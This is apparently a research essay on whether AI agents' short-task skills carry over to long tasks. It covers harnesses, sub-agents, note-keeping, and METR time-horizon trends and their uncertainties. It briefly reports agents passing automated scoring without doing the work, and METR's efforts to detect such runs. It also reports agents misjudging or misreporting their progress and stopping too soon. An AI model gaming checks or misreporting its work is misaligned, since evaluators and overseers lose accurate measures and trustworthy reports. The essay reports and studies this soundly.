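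A wrong label doesn't prove that the agent has lost track of its work. GPT-5.5 completed one task after mislabelling both of its middle stages, and models may have read the labels differently from the researchers. The calls are also short compared with a month-long project. Still, a harness that relies on the agent's own reports to decide when to stop will sometimes stop too soon. *Wink* (2026) sorted unrecovered coding runs by hand and attributed 22% of them to premature stopping and another 11% to misjudging the state of the work.

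Agents also forget steps when nothing reminds them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but missed small steps that produced no error when skipped. Progress counters seemed to help agents stay on task during long loops, but by the time a loop ended, they had often forgotten steps that had no counter.

Checking a finished run is difficult too. *Locating Hidden Failures* asked six leading models to find the first mistake in records of other agents' work. The best found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the command-line runs, and accuracy fell as the records got longer. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on this task. When it chose the best of several attempts by an agent, success on a command-line benchmark rose from 82% to 90%. Self-checking may therefore need its own training instead of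 improving automatically with general ability. This fits the conclusion of Chen and colleagues' survey that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

### Planning

Planning matters most to the argument for superexponential growth, but it has the weakest evidence. A clean test would make plans longer while keeping every step equally difficult, and would have software carry out the steps so that execution errors couldn't affect the result. No such test seems to exist for language-model agents. Sinha and colleagues did the reverse, supplying the plan and testing the model's execution.

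The available tests all change something else as well. ToolMaze adds branches as its tasks get longer, and *Hell or High Water* tests backup plans of only a few steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) comes closer, because it measures errors at different depths in a chain of reasoning. It models the error rate as rising linearly with the number of steps already taken, so errors accumulate faster than they would at a constant rate. This effect was modest over the 60 steps measured. But the errors were in tracking a changing state, which is only one part of planning.

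Peng and colleagues suggest distinguishing the number of stages in a task from the depth of the dependencies between them. Renaming a hundred unrelated items is a lot of work but needs almost no planning, while changing how a program stores its data may take only four stages, each of which depends on the one before. A test that varied number and depth separately could show which of them makes agents fail.

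*Locating Hidden Failures* provides indirect evidence that planning matters. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error. Failures more often began with mistakes in reasoning and planning. However, failed runs aren't enough to tell whether agents plan worse as tasks get longer or whether longer tasks just give a bad plan more time to do harm.

### Tool use

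Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested tool use over 196 calls by having a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers from each call to the next, and a single copying error would make the final code wrong.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With one group of servers, it produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs it finished. A constant error rate of about one in 400 calls would give the same result. However, another 71 runs never produced a code, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or the researchers abandoned the run during development. Almost half of these ended within the first 24 calls.

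In the finished runs that failed, the tools worked correctly but the model had given one of them a wrong number. Its most common mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. In seven long runs it skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which random mistakes at a constant rate wouldn't explain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that errors per call stay constant.

The model succeeded far less often when the software didn't return its earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Putting the same text in the model's visible messages instead didn't help, and those runs usually failed within 24 calls. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that models do better when they see less of their past. The results probably differ because the running total in their task was always in the latest answer, while the MD5 task required the model to keep track of several numbers and its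 place in the procedure.

A harness can also help by keeping the information the agent needs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that agents fully completed more computer tasks when the harness tracked the task's state, limited the text in each step and had a separate model audit the work.

### How the skills compare

A model may still be able to use a skill on longer tasks but use it less reliably. For example, it does the same addition on turn 100 as on turn 1, but it may get more of the sums wrong. This supports only the weakest version of the claim that skills transfer, because a long task repeats the skill so many times that small drops in accuracy matter.

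Researchers have isolated the effect of length only for execution, and mostly with older models doing very simple work. They have not isolated it for planning. The tests of error recovery, self-checking and tool use either cover short tasks or change other things along with length.

| Skill | Does it hold as tasks get longer? | What makes it worse | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Declines in models that answer at once; GPT-5 managed over 2,000 simple steps | The model's own past errors, long records, reliance on old information | Reasoning first, larger models, a shorter record when old details don't matter |
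| Error recovery | Unknown; the injected-failure tests are short or also add branches | Wrong results that look normal, lasting faults, few error messages | Clear feedback, warnings that tools may fail |
| Self-checking | Partly; some models report progress less accurately as work goes on, and finding mistakes is harder in long records | Steps that produce no error when skipped, lack of outside feedback | Progress counters, separate checkers trained for the job |
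| Planning | Unknown; no clean test | Possibly deeper dependencies between stages | Unknown |
| Tool use | Unclear; one model completed 196 calls correctly in some runs, but errors per call by length are unknown | Losing track of numbers or of the place in a procedure | Keeping the model's reasoning available, having software track the state of the task |

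## Dividing a long task into short ones with a harness

An agent may be able to finish a long task even if its model can only do short ones. A harness can split the input, store intermediate results and start fresh copies of the model, so that each copy works on something about as short as the tasks it trained on. Skills learned on short tasks would then carry over because no copy works on a long one. But the agent still has to learn how to divide the work and combine the results.

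### Summaries, notes, sub-agents and recursive calls

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) illustrates this with a task in which an agent gets a file of 6,374 general-knowledge questions and has to decide whether more of the answers are people or things. The file doesn't label the questions, so the agent can't count each kind with a text search and has to interpret every question.

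With context summaries, the agent reads from the top and keeps a running count. Whenever its context window fills up, it continues from a summary, such as "1,500 questions read, 340 people, 130 things, continue at line 1,501". It can go on like this indefinitely, but it can't tell from the summary which questions, if any, it mislabelled.

With external notes, the agent writes the label of each question to a file outside its context window. It can check any label later, but it has to know which one to check, and a wrong label stays in the file until the agent corrects it.

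The main agent splits the reading among sub-agents, giving each one a thousand questions. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context window and reports only its counts. This keeps the main agent's context short, but the main agent never sees the questions and can't easily tell whether the counts are right.

In a harness called a recursive language model (RLM), the main model delegates work by writing programs that call a language model. The file is stored in a programming environment, and the main model receives only what its programs print. In one run, it wrote a program that sent the questions to fresh copies of the model 20 at a time and added up the labels. The run took 321 calls but only seven turns by the main model. It counted 1,442 people and 568 things and gave the right answer. In principle, each copy could divide its own share in the same way, though most of the experiments allowed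 only one level of calls.

### Learning to keep notes

An earlier system learned to keep notes on short texts and then used the skill on much longer ones. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions about a text while reading only 5,000 tokens at a time. After each piece, the model rewrites its notes of up to 1,024 tokens and discards the piece. At the end, it answers from the notes alone. A correct answer rewards every rewrite of the notes.

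The training texts had about 28,000 tokens at first and up to 60,000 later, so the model rewrote its notes roughly 6 to 12 times per text. The longest test texts had 3.5 million tokens and needed about 700 rewrites. The 7B model answered 80% of questions correctly at 56,000 tokens and 72% at 3.5 million. If each rewrite had the same chance of losing a necessary fact, this decline would mean about one loss in 6,000 rewrites, but the estimate is rough because there were only 128 test questions. A model of the same size that read the whole text at once, with a nominal context window of a million tokens, answered no questions correctly at 896,000 tokens. Models that used the note-keeping harness without being trained to use it also did much worse as the texts got longer.

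In one failure, the model lost a fact it needed because its notes were full. It had to find the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. Early on, it filled its notes with irrelevant facts. On turn 289 it read that Tata Consultancy Services had its headquarters in Mumbai, but it added this at the end of its notes, where there was no space left. On turn 433 it learned that Warrier had worked for that company, but by then it had lost the location.

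The model always knew the question before it started reading, which makes it much easier to decide what to keep. An agent rebuilding a payroll program can't know on the first day which details it will need in week three. A simple search also works well on these questions. When software gave an ordinary 7B model the eight passages most similar to the question, that model got 65% right at 3.5 million tokens without any training in note-keeping.

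### Inputs up to 64 times longer than in training

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on long versions. In the RLM, the same model did both the main and the delegated work, but it learned only from what it wrote in the main role.

The longest test, MRCRv2, asks for one particular passage from a long conversation that contains several similar ones. The training conversations had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two such passages, while the test conversations had 2 to 4 million tokens and eight. The table shows scores out of 100 on the long versions, before and after training on the short versions of all six tasks:

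| Task | Test input compared with training | No harness | Programs only | Programs and model calls (RLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2: find a passage | 64 times | 0, 1 | 0, 56 | 2, 88 |
| GraphWalks: follow links in a network | 2 to 8 times | 8, 8 | 14, 84 | 30, 98 |
| LongBench Pro: varied questions on long texts | 8 times | 30, 37 | 11, 28 | 26, 40 |
| OOLONG: label and count items | 8 times | 32, 32 | 14, 0 | 32, 60 |
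| OOLONG-Pairs: find matching pairs of users | 4 times | 24, 28 | 10, 34 | 18, 75 |
| Ada-LEval: pick the best answer from a list | 16 times | 28, 36 | 16, 32 | 24, 46 |

Training raised the average score from 22 to 68 with the RLM and from 20 to 24 without a harness, so practice on short inputs carried over much better with the harness. But each result comes from a single training run, and the tests have only 20 to 115 questions per task.

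The comparison for the 64-fold increase is also lopsided. Those inputs are about 8 to 15 times as long as the context window the model was built for, so it had almost no chance of succeeding without a harness. OOLONG-Pairs and Ada-LEval are fairer comparisons because their test inputs fit in the window. The RLM scored 47 points higher on OOLONG-Pairs and 10 points higher on Ada-LEval.

Much of the success on MRCRv2 and GraphWalks came from ordinary code. A program that searches a text works the same way however long the text is, and the harness that allowed programs but no model calls did well on both tasks. Human experts would probably write a program too, and would need little more time even when the input is 64 times as long, so the task hardly grows when measured in human time.

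The MRCRv2 result also depended on the instructions. The researchers had told the model to plan, delegate and keep its own record short. When they repeated the training without this advice, the other five tasks showed similar trends, but on MRCRv2 the model learned a method that failed on the long inputs.

OOLONG, which includes the question-labelling task, is better evidence for dividing work among copies of a model, because programs alone scored zero after training. In one training run, the main model labelled 787 questions in eight turns, with 41 calls to copies of itself. In the test run with 6,374 questions, it used nearly the same program, and its own work was no longer.

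### Other subjects and harder tasks

The same way of dividing work can apply to different subjects. In one experiment, the model trained on ranking 300 tweets by an implied attitude, such as accusing a Gulf monarchy of duplicity. It then had to rank 300 conversations by whether an AI had presented a role-played identity as its real one. In both cases it wrote a program that got a relevance score for each document and sorted the results. The RLM transferred best in all three experiments of this kind, but the researchers had chosen each pair of subjects because the work divides in the same way.

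Transfer was weaker on eight harder benchmarks that don't share a structure with the training tasks. The table shows average scores for the 30B model and for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and stronger one:

| Set-up | 30B model | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, trained on the six short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |

The harness made the weaker model worse, and training on short tasks only brought it back to about where it had started. The stronger model gained a lot from the harness but little from the training. A harness therefore doesn't replace ability, because the model has to be good enough to use it.

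To get further, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, study examples from each benchmark and write a program for dividing that kind of task. Opus then invented tasks that the same program could solve. After Qwen3.8-27B was trained to imitate successful runs on these tasks, its average score on the real benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 58.5. This is a large gain, but the training tasks were designed for each benchmark, so Qwen didn't have to discover how to divide an unfamiliar task.

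This method could reduce the time needed for practice, which otherwise grows with task length. On three of the benchmarks, software supplied ready-made replies to the main model's calls, so the model could practise dividing a task without sub-agents doing the parts. The average run took 60% to 78% less time than on the real benchmark. If this worked for month-long projects, an agent could practise managing them without spending a month on each attempt. But someone would have to invent realistic replies, including the mistakes and misunderstandings that sub-agents produce.

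### Dividing, passing on and fitting together

An agent that divides its work can learn a bad method from short tasks. Pi, a coding harness in the same study, lets a main agent give work to sub-agents, but the main agent can't call them from inside a program. In one training run with 787 questions, the main agent asked a sub-agent to count the questions in two categories with a text search, which can't work because the file has no labels. The sub-agent reported 12 questions in one category and 1 in the other. The comparison happened to be right and earned a full reward. In the test with 6,374 questions, the agent made the same requests, got the same two numbers and gave the wrong answer.

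Chen and colleagues describe research in which harnesses that split tasks more finely sometimes did worse, because the instructions for each step no longer matched what the step needed. They also cite a test on well-defined data tasks in which planning everything in advance, and revising the plan only when necessary, was as accurate as replanning at every step and used between a third and half of the tokens. The question-labelling task is similar, because an agent can see from the start how to divide it. In a payroll rebuild, however, the agent may discover in the second week that it divided the program in the wrong place.

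Deciding what to pass on is a separate skill. Summaries tend to drop details that only later steps need. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a potentially dangerous case, in which a summary leaves out a safety rule from the start of a task because the rule has not come up since. Notes can also keep facts that are no longer true. In one benchmark where later information revised earlier facts, seven systems answered an average of only 27.9% of questions correctly.

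Zhang and colleagues tested handovers with chains of four tasks, in which the agent had to solve each task to see the next. Their trained 27B model solved 97.5% of these tasks when given them one at a time, so it should have completed about 90% of the chains if the tasks didn't affect one another. It completed 55% when it worked through each chain in one record. Advising the model to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy after each success reduced this to 47%, but training it on such handovers raised it to 78%. Starting afresh clearly helps once a model has learned how to do it. But the training chains were as long as the test chains, and solving a task required no information from earlier ones, so a handover could lose little that the next copy needed.

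Large projects also require the agent to detect when the parts don't fit together. In the run with 6,374 questions, six labels came back as "country", which wasn't a permitted category. The main model detected this and counted them as locations. A mismatch would be much harder to detect if one sub-agent stored working hours in minutes and another assumed quarter-hours, because each module could pass its own tests. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Most modules depend on only a few others, so the number of pairs that could conflict in this way grows more slowly, but coordination work can still grow faster than the number of modules.

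Keeping each record short may not prevent every breakdown. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which models run a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the context window was.

### Whether gains from a harness support the claim

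METR measures a model together with its harness, so improving either one can lengthen the time horizon. In the question-labelling task, the agent handled three doublings of input without further training. Each doubling required more computing power but no new capability, which goes beyond what even the strongest version of the transfer claim predicts.

But this is largely a short task repeated thousands of times, which METR would not count as a long one. It also tolerates errors. With 1,442 people and 568 things, the agent could have mislabelled hundreds of questions and still given the right answer. By contrast, one wrong module in a payroll program can make every payslip wrong. A harness can stop errors from becoming more frequent as the record grows, but the agent still has to halve its error rate each time the task length doubles.

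Adopting a harness can also double task length once or twice in a single step, which looks like acceleration even if later doublings take as long as before. Gains from a harness support the strongest version of the claim only if learning to divide projects of one length reduces the total work needed to reach the next. That total includes the work that people and stronger models put into designing the harness and its training tasks. Recursive calls could have this effect, because an agent that can manage week-long projects might divide a month-long project into four of them. Researchers could test this by measuring how much extra training an agent needs for each doubling, using projects whose parts depend on one another.

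## What the measured task lengths of successive models show

The longest task that an AI agent can complete about half of the time has grown from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in 2026. That is about 16 doublings, far more than any training experiment covers. If capability grows at a steady pace, the doubling time should stay constant when each doubling needs as much new capability as the last, but keep shrinking when skills carry over so well that each doubling needs less.

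A one-time gain would instead speed up growth only temporarily. Since 2024, AI companies have greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, partly to train models to work as agents. Horizons might double faster during this expansion and then go back to doubling at the old pace. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, this would look like two parallel lines joined by a steeper stretch.

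### Doubling times since 2019

Kwa and colleagues estimated that task length doubled about every seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. When they left out their shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. METR's January 2026 revision, with a larger set of tasks, put it at about 131 days for the period since 2023.

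In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results that included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time for task length was about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time in months |
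|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 6.1 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 4.4 |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 4.3 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Up to 2026 | 3.6 |

These figures make a constant doubling time since 2019 very unlikely. But the periods overlap and the tasks changed, so the rows don't measure successive doublings. For example, the slow growth Greenblatt reported for 2024 falls within the period for which METR later found an average doubling time of 131 days. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore probably comes from the change in tasks.

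Greenblatt had thought that expanding reinforcement learning might bring a sudden jump, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Progress had been faster than before, but there were no very large jumps. If agent training brought a one-time gain, it was spread over many models.

### Three curves that are hard to tell apart

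Suppose the horizon grew from four minutes in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 40 hours three and a half years later. This is roughly what METR found. Three simple growth curves connect these two points. The doubling time can stay at 4.6 months throughout, each doubling can take 5% less time than the one before, or the doubling time can change once, from 7 months to 3.6, after 18 months:

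| Months after March 2023 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 5% shorter | One change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 25 minutes | 19 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 18 | 62 minutes | 43 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 24 | 155 minutes | 106 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 36 | 16 hours | 13 hours | 13 hours |
| 42 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 54 | 250 hours | 520 hours | 400 hours |

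The last two curves both end with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Up to that point they never differ by more than a factor of 1.8, and a year later they still differ by only a factor of 1.3. But only the curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking ever reaches an infinite horizon, in 2032.

METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which becomes infinite at a definite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. The comparison covered models released up to March 2025, so it doesn't include most of the recent speed-up.

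*How to game the METR plot* argues that even the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of human time, so solving one more task tends to multiply a model's horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. METR also favours testing models that seem likely to set a record. These choices explain why horizons grow by multiples, but not why the increases come at regular intervals, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

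### Reliability and repeated runs

Kwa and colleagues read records of agents' runs and attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. They didn't measure how the horizon changes when one skill improves and the others stay fixed, so this attribution is an informed judgment.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) adds that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill that single steps require. This could mean that they plan badly or can't recover from errors, but a constant chance of failure, as in Ord's first model, would produce the same pattern.

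Repeated runs of the same task can help show how much random slips matter. METR has each agent attempt each task six times. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success in every run, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

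In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. If only the task's length and chance had mattered, the figure would have been about 60%. So agents mostly fail at particular tasks, either because they lack an ability the task requires or because they make the same mistake every time. Making fewer random slips would help them little on those tasks. This fits the earlier description of a pool of subtasks, some of which an agent can do and some of which it can't, better than it fits random errors at a steady rate.

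### Whether later doublings are easier

METR's trend line gives only the doubling time, which is T in Kokotajlo's formula T = n/r. The doubling time can shrink because each doubling requires fewer new skills (n), as the transfer argument predicts, or because AIs learn skills faster (r).

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis comes closest to measuring n separately. A simple version of it fits the results of all 26 AIs on all 228 tasks with

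log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is an AI's chance of success on tasks that take a person time t, α is the AI's overall ability, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line, so every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend, and their version predicted success on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than a straight line by all 12 measures.

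If later doublings needed less new capability, f should flatten as tasks get longer. Instead, it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises in nearly a straight line from 30 minutes to 30 hours, a range of about six doublings. Each of these doublings adds about as much difficulty as the one before.

For example, suppose each doubling beyond 30 minutes adds one unit of difficulty. If AIs gain a unit of ability every four months, horizons double every four months. If they later gain a unit every three months, horizons double every three months, even though no doubling has become easier. According to Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, this faster gain in ability is the more likely explanation of the recent speed-up.

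METR's published horizons are closer to a measure of ability than of task length. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the AIs' abilities to fit METR's graph, the two sets of figures matched almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). So an upward bend in METR's graph mainly means that overall ability is growing faster.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a separate analysis of METR's data, also found that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, and a straight-line fit explained 81% of the variation. This confirms the general pattern, but a single straight line can't show whether the slope changes at particular task lengths.

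The slope β measures how steeply an agent's success falls as tasks get longer, so newer agents should have a smaller β if they are better at using their skills on long tasks. METR's original method gives each AI its own slope. A version with one slope for all AIs predicted tasks left out of the fitting better on all but one of the 12 measures. Newer agents succeed more often at every length, but there is no clear sign that their success falls more gently as tasks get longer. Ord's analysis of failure rates reached a similar conclusion. However, individual slopes may predict worse only because each AI has too few long tasks to estimate its slope well.

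### What the straight line leaves open

This is the best evidence in METR's record against the strongest version of the transfer claim, but Nguyen and Fithian build the ability scale from success rates, not from the resources developers spend. Two steps of the same size on that scale might take very different amounts of training, so later doublings could still take fewer resources even if each requires at least as large a step in ability.

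The shape of f is also least certain for long tasks, where it matters most. Few tasks in the data take longer than eight hours, and none takes longer than 30. The type of curve that Nguyen and Fithian used has to straighten at its ends, so it could miss a bend there. They see no reason why f must follow the same line beyond 30 hours, where it could become flatter or steeper.

Some defenders of the argument expect the change to come after that point. Lifland expected substantial acceleration to begin at task lengths of weeks to months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a reason why it might, which is that longer tasks tend to be easier to divide. Several people can hardly share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, though the parts keep affecting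 one another. A month-long job divides fairly well, and people almost always split projects that take years into smaller ones.

If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might be a two-month task. The straight line up to 30 hours is not evidence for or against this version, but it is evidence against forecasts in which every doubling gets easier by the same percentage, starting with tasks that take minutes.

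### How uncertain the longest horizons are

METR's measurements became less precise just as the doublings sped up. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its test suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is about 13 months of progress at the latest rate.

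Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Taken literally, the two estimates imply a doubling time of two months, but the interval is so wide that they are also compatible with hardly any progress. Comparing neighbouring models therefore can't show whether doubling times are shrinking.

Cheating adds a larger uncertainty. Agents sometimes pass a task's automated scoring without doing the work. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, then has to decide how to score them. Depending on that decision, its estimate of task length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, a difference of 4.6 doublings.

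The logistic curve explains how the range can be so wide. With β equal to 1 and natural logarithms, as in the invented agent example, an agent with an 11-hour horizon succeeds on 41% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon succeeds on 94%. Raising the 94% to 97% would double the horizon to 540 hours. Once an agent solves nearly all the tasks in the suite, its horizon is extrapolated to lengths that nobody has tested, and a few disputed runs can change the estimate by as much as months of progress would.

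The human times are uncertain too. METR used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks that had too few valid human successes, and according to Cotra this is more common among long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

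The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all horizons equally shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, for example, those tasks would have shorter recorded times than typical experts would need. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

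### Tasks that require judgment

METR's November report also covered work without a clearly right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

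These results limit what we can infer from the horizon about general agentic skills. An agent that had learned general skills in planning and checking its work should also have become better at designing a test. It may have, but not by enough to be useful. Agents probably lack judgment about what makes a test or an argument good, which they don't acquire by getting better at long tasks with checkable results. Length doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since judging an argument takes far less time than the week-long software tasks that the best models can now do.

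Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of about five doublings. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more ways than messiness. Still, if general skills were making every further doubling easier, they should have done so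 for internal work too.

### AI assistance and other causes

The most important rival explanation is that AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining this, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

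METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it said this was substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other factors probably mattered more than AI when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

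Even the lower figure of 1.4 is large enough to explain the latest change in doubling times without any contribution from transfer. The fall from 4.3 months to 3.6 means that horizons grow about 1.2 times as fast. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.4, it would make progress 1.32 times as fast by itself. This comparison is rough, because the index doesn't measure task length and the 80% applies only to Anthropic.

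Like transfer, AI assistance could keep doubling times shrinking in the future, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

Another possible cause is training aimed at particular subjects. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these subjects, and AI companies have trained models on them with reinforcement learning. Another measure, in which models had no access to outside tools, showed no acceleration, but there was too little early data to be sure. METR's tasks are also mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. If horizons grew faster because developers trained models more on similar tasks, we can learn little from this about whether skills carry over to different or longer work.

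Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, progress could also have jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Unreleased models, however, kept improving at the faster pace, and including them raised the estimated speed-up on the index from about 1.7 times to 1.9. This is evidence against a single jump in overall capability at Anthropic, but METR has not published a comparable series of horizons for unreleased models.

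### What a trend line can say about transfer

A trend line relates task length to the date, so it doesn't show why task length grew. Many combinations of easier doublings, faster research and more practice produce the same line. The choice of curve fitted to the models' results doesn't help to separate these causes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and also tried a curve based on a different assumption about how success declines with difficulty. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order. The paper treats horizons as summaries of results on one benchmark, not as measurements of a mechanism.

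If AI assistance keeps growing but the doubling time stays at about 3.6 months, later doublings must be getting harder, or something else must be slowing progress. That would count against the strongest version of the claim. Shrinking doubling times would be much weaker evidence for it, since AI assistance could also explain them.

A better test would compare the horizon with a measure of ability on short tasks instead of with the date. Suppose a ten-point gain on that measure once brought two doublings of the horizon. If later ten-point gains brought three doublings and then four, the same improvement in short-task ability would be lengthening the horizon by more each time, regardless of the speed of research. If each gain still brought two, the doublings would not be getting easier. Nguyen and Fithian's straight line suggests the second result for tasks between 30 minutes and 30 hours.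 Testing tasks of weeks and months, where the effect should be largest if the argument is right, would require many more long tasks with measured human times than METR had when the recent speed-up began.

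## Very long projects that AI agents have attempted

METR had few tasks longer than a working day when horizons began doubling faster, so the evidence about projects that take people months comes mostly from individual cases. One of the most detailed is in Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 report for Redwood Research. He had agents work on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work.

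In one project, the agents' program had beaten, or come close to beating, a large closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, he expected the agents to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code quality was low.

Neither result gives a time horizon directly, because a horizon is based only on completed tasks. A year's work on a three-year project is a third of it, and three months' work on a 30-year project is less than 1%. Greenblatt also considered other people's demonstrations, and put the 50% horizon of public models in March 2026 between a month and several years. This estimate covers easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas, and it lets agents spend about as much as people would cost. The range from one month to three years spans about five doublings.

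Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to build, which measures of progress to use and how to set up the work. While the agents worked, he reminded them of their priorities, nudged them to continue when they treated the work as finished, and told them to clean up their code, although his instructions already covered this. He thinks 15 minutes of advice every day or so would have helped a lot, since many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. The agents were still poor at setting priorities and judging when they were done, but these weaknesses rarely ruined the work.

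### Writing tests, failing and fixing

The agents could recover from mistakes because they had a way to find them. Suppose they are rebuilding the payroll program. They first write a test that runs the old and new programs on 100,000 past payslips, and the new program gets 30,000 wrong. An agent examines one of these, finds that the new program ignores unpaid leave, corrects it and runs the test again. Now 22,000 are wrong, and the agent picks another. A fresh copy of the model can join at any point because it can tell from the failing payslips what to do next.

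This loop works best when agents can write good tests, run them with few resources, tell from a failure what to fix, and improve the program a little at a time. The tests can be wrong, so Greenblatt suggests having several agents write separate sets and improve them as the work goes on. The loop is less useful for software that is hard to build in small steps, such as systems that run many processes at once.

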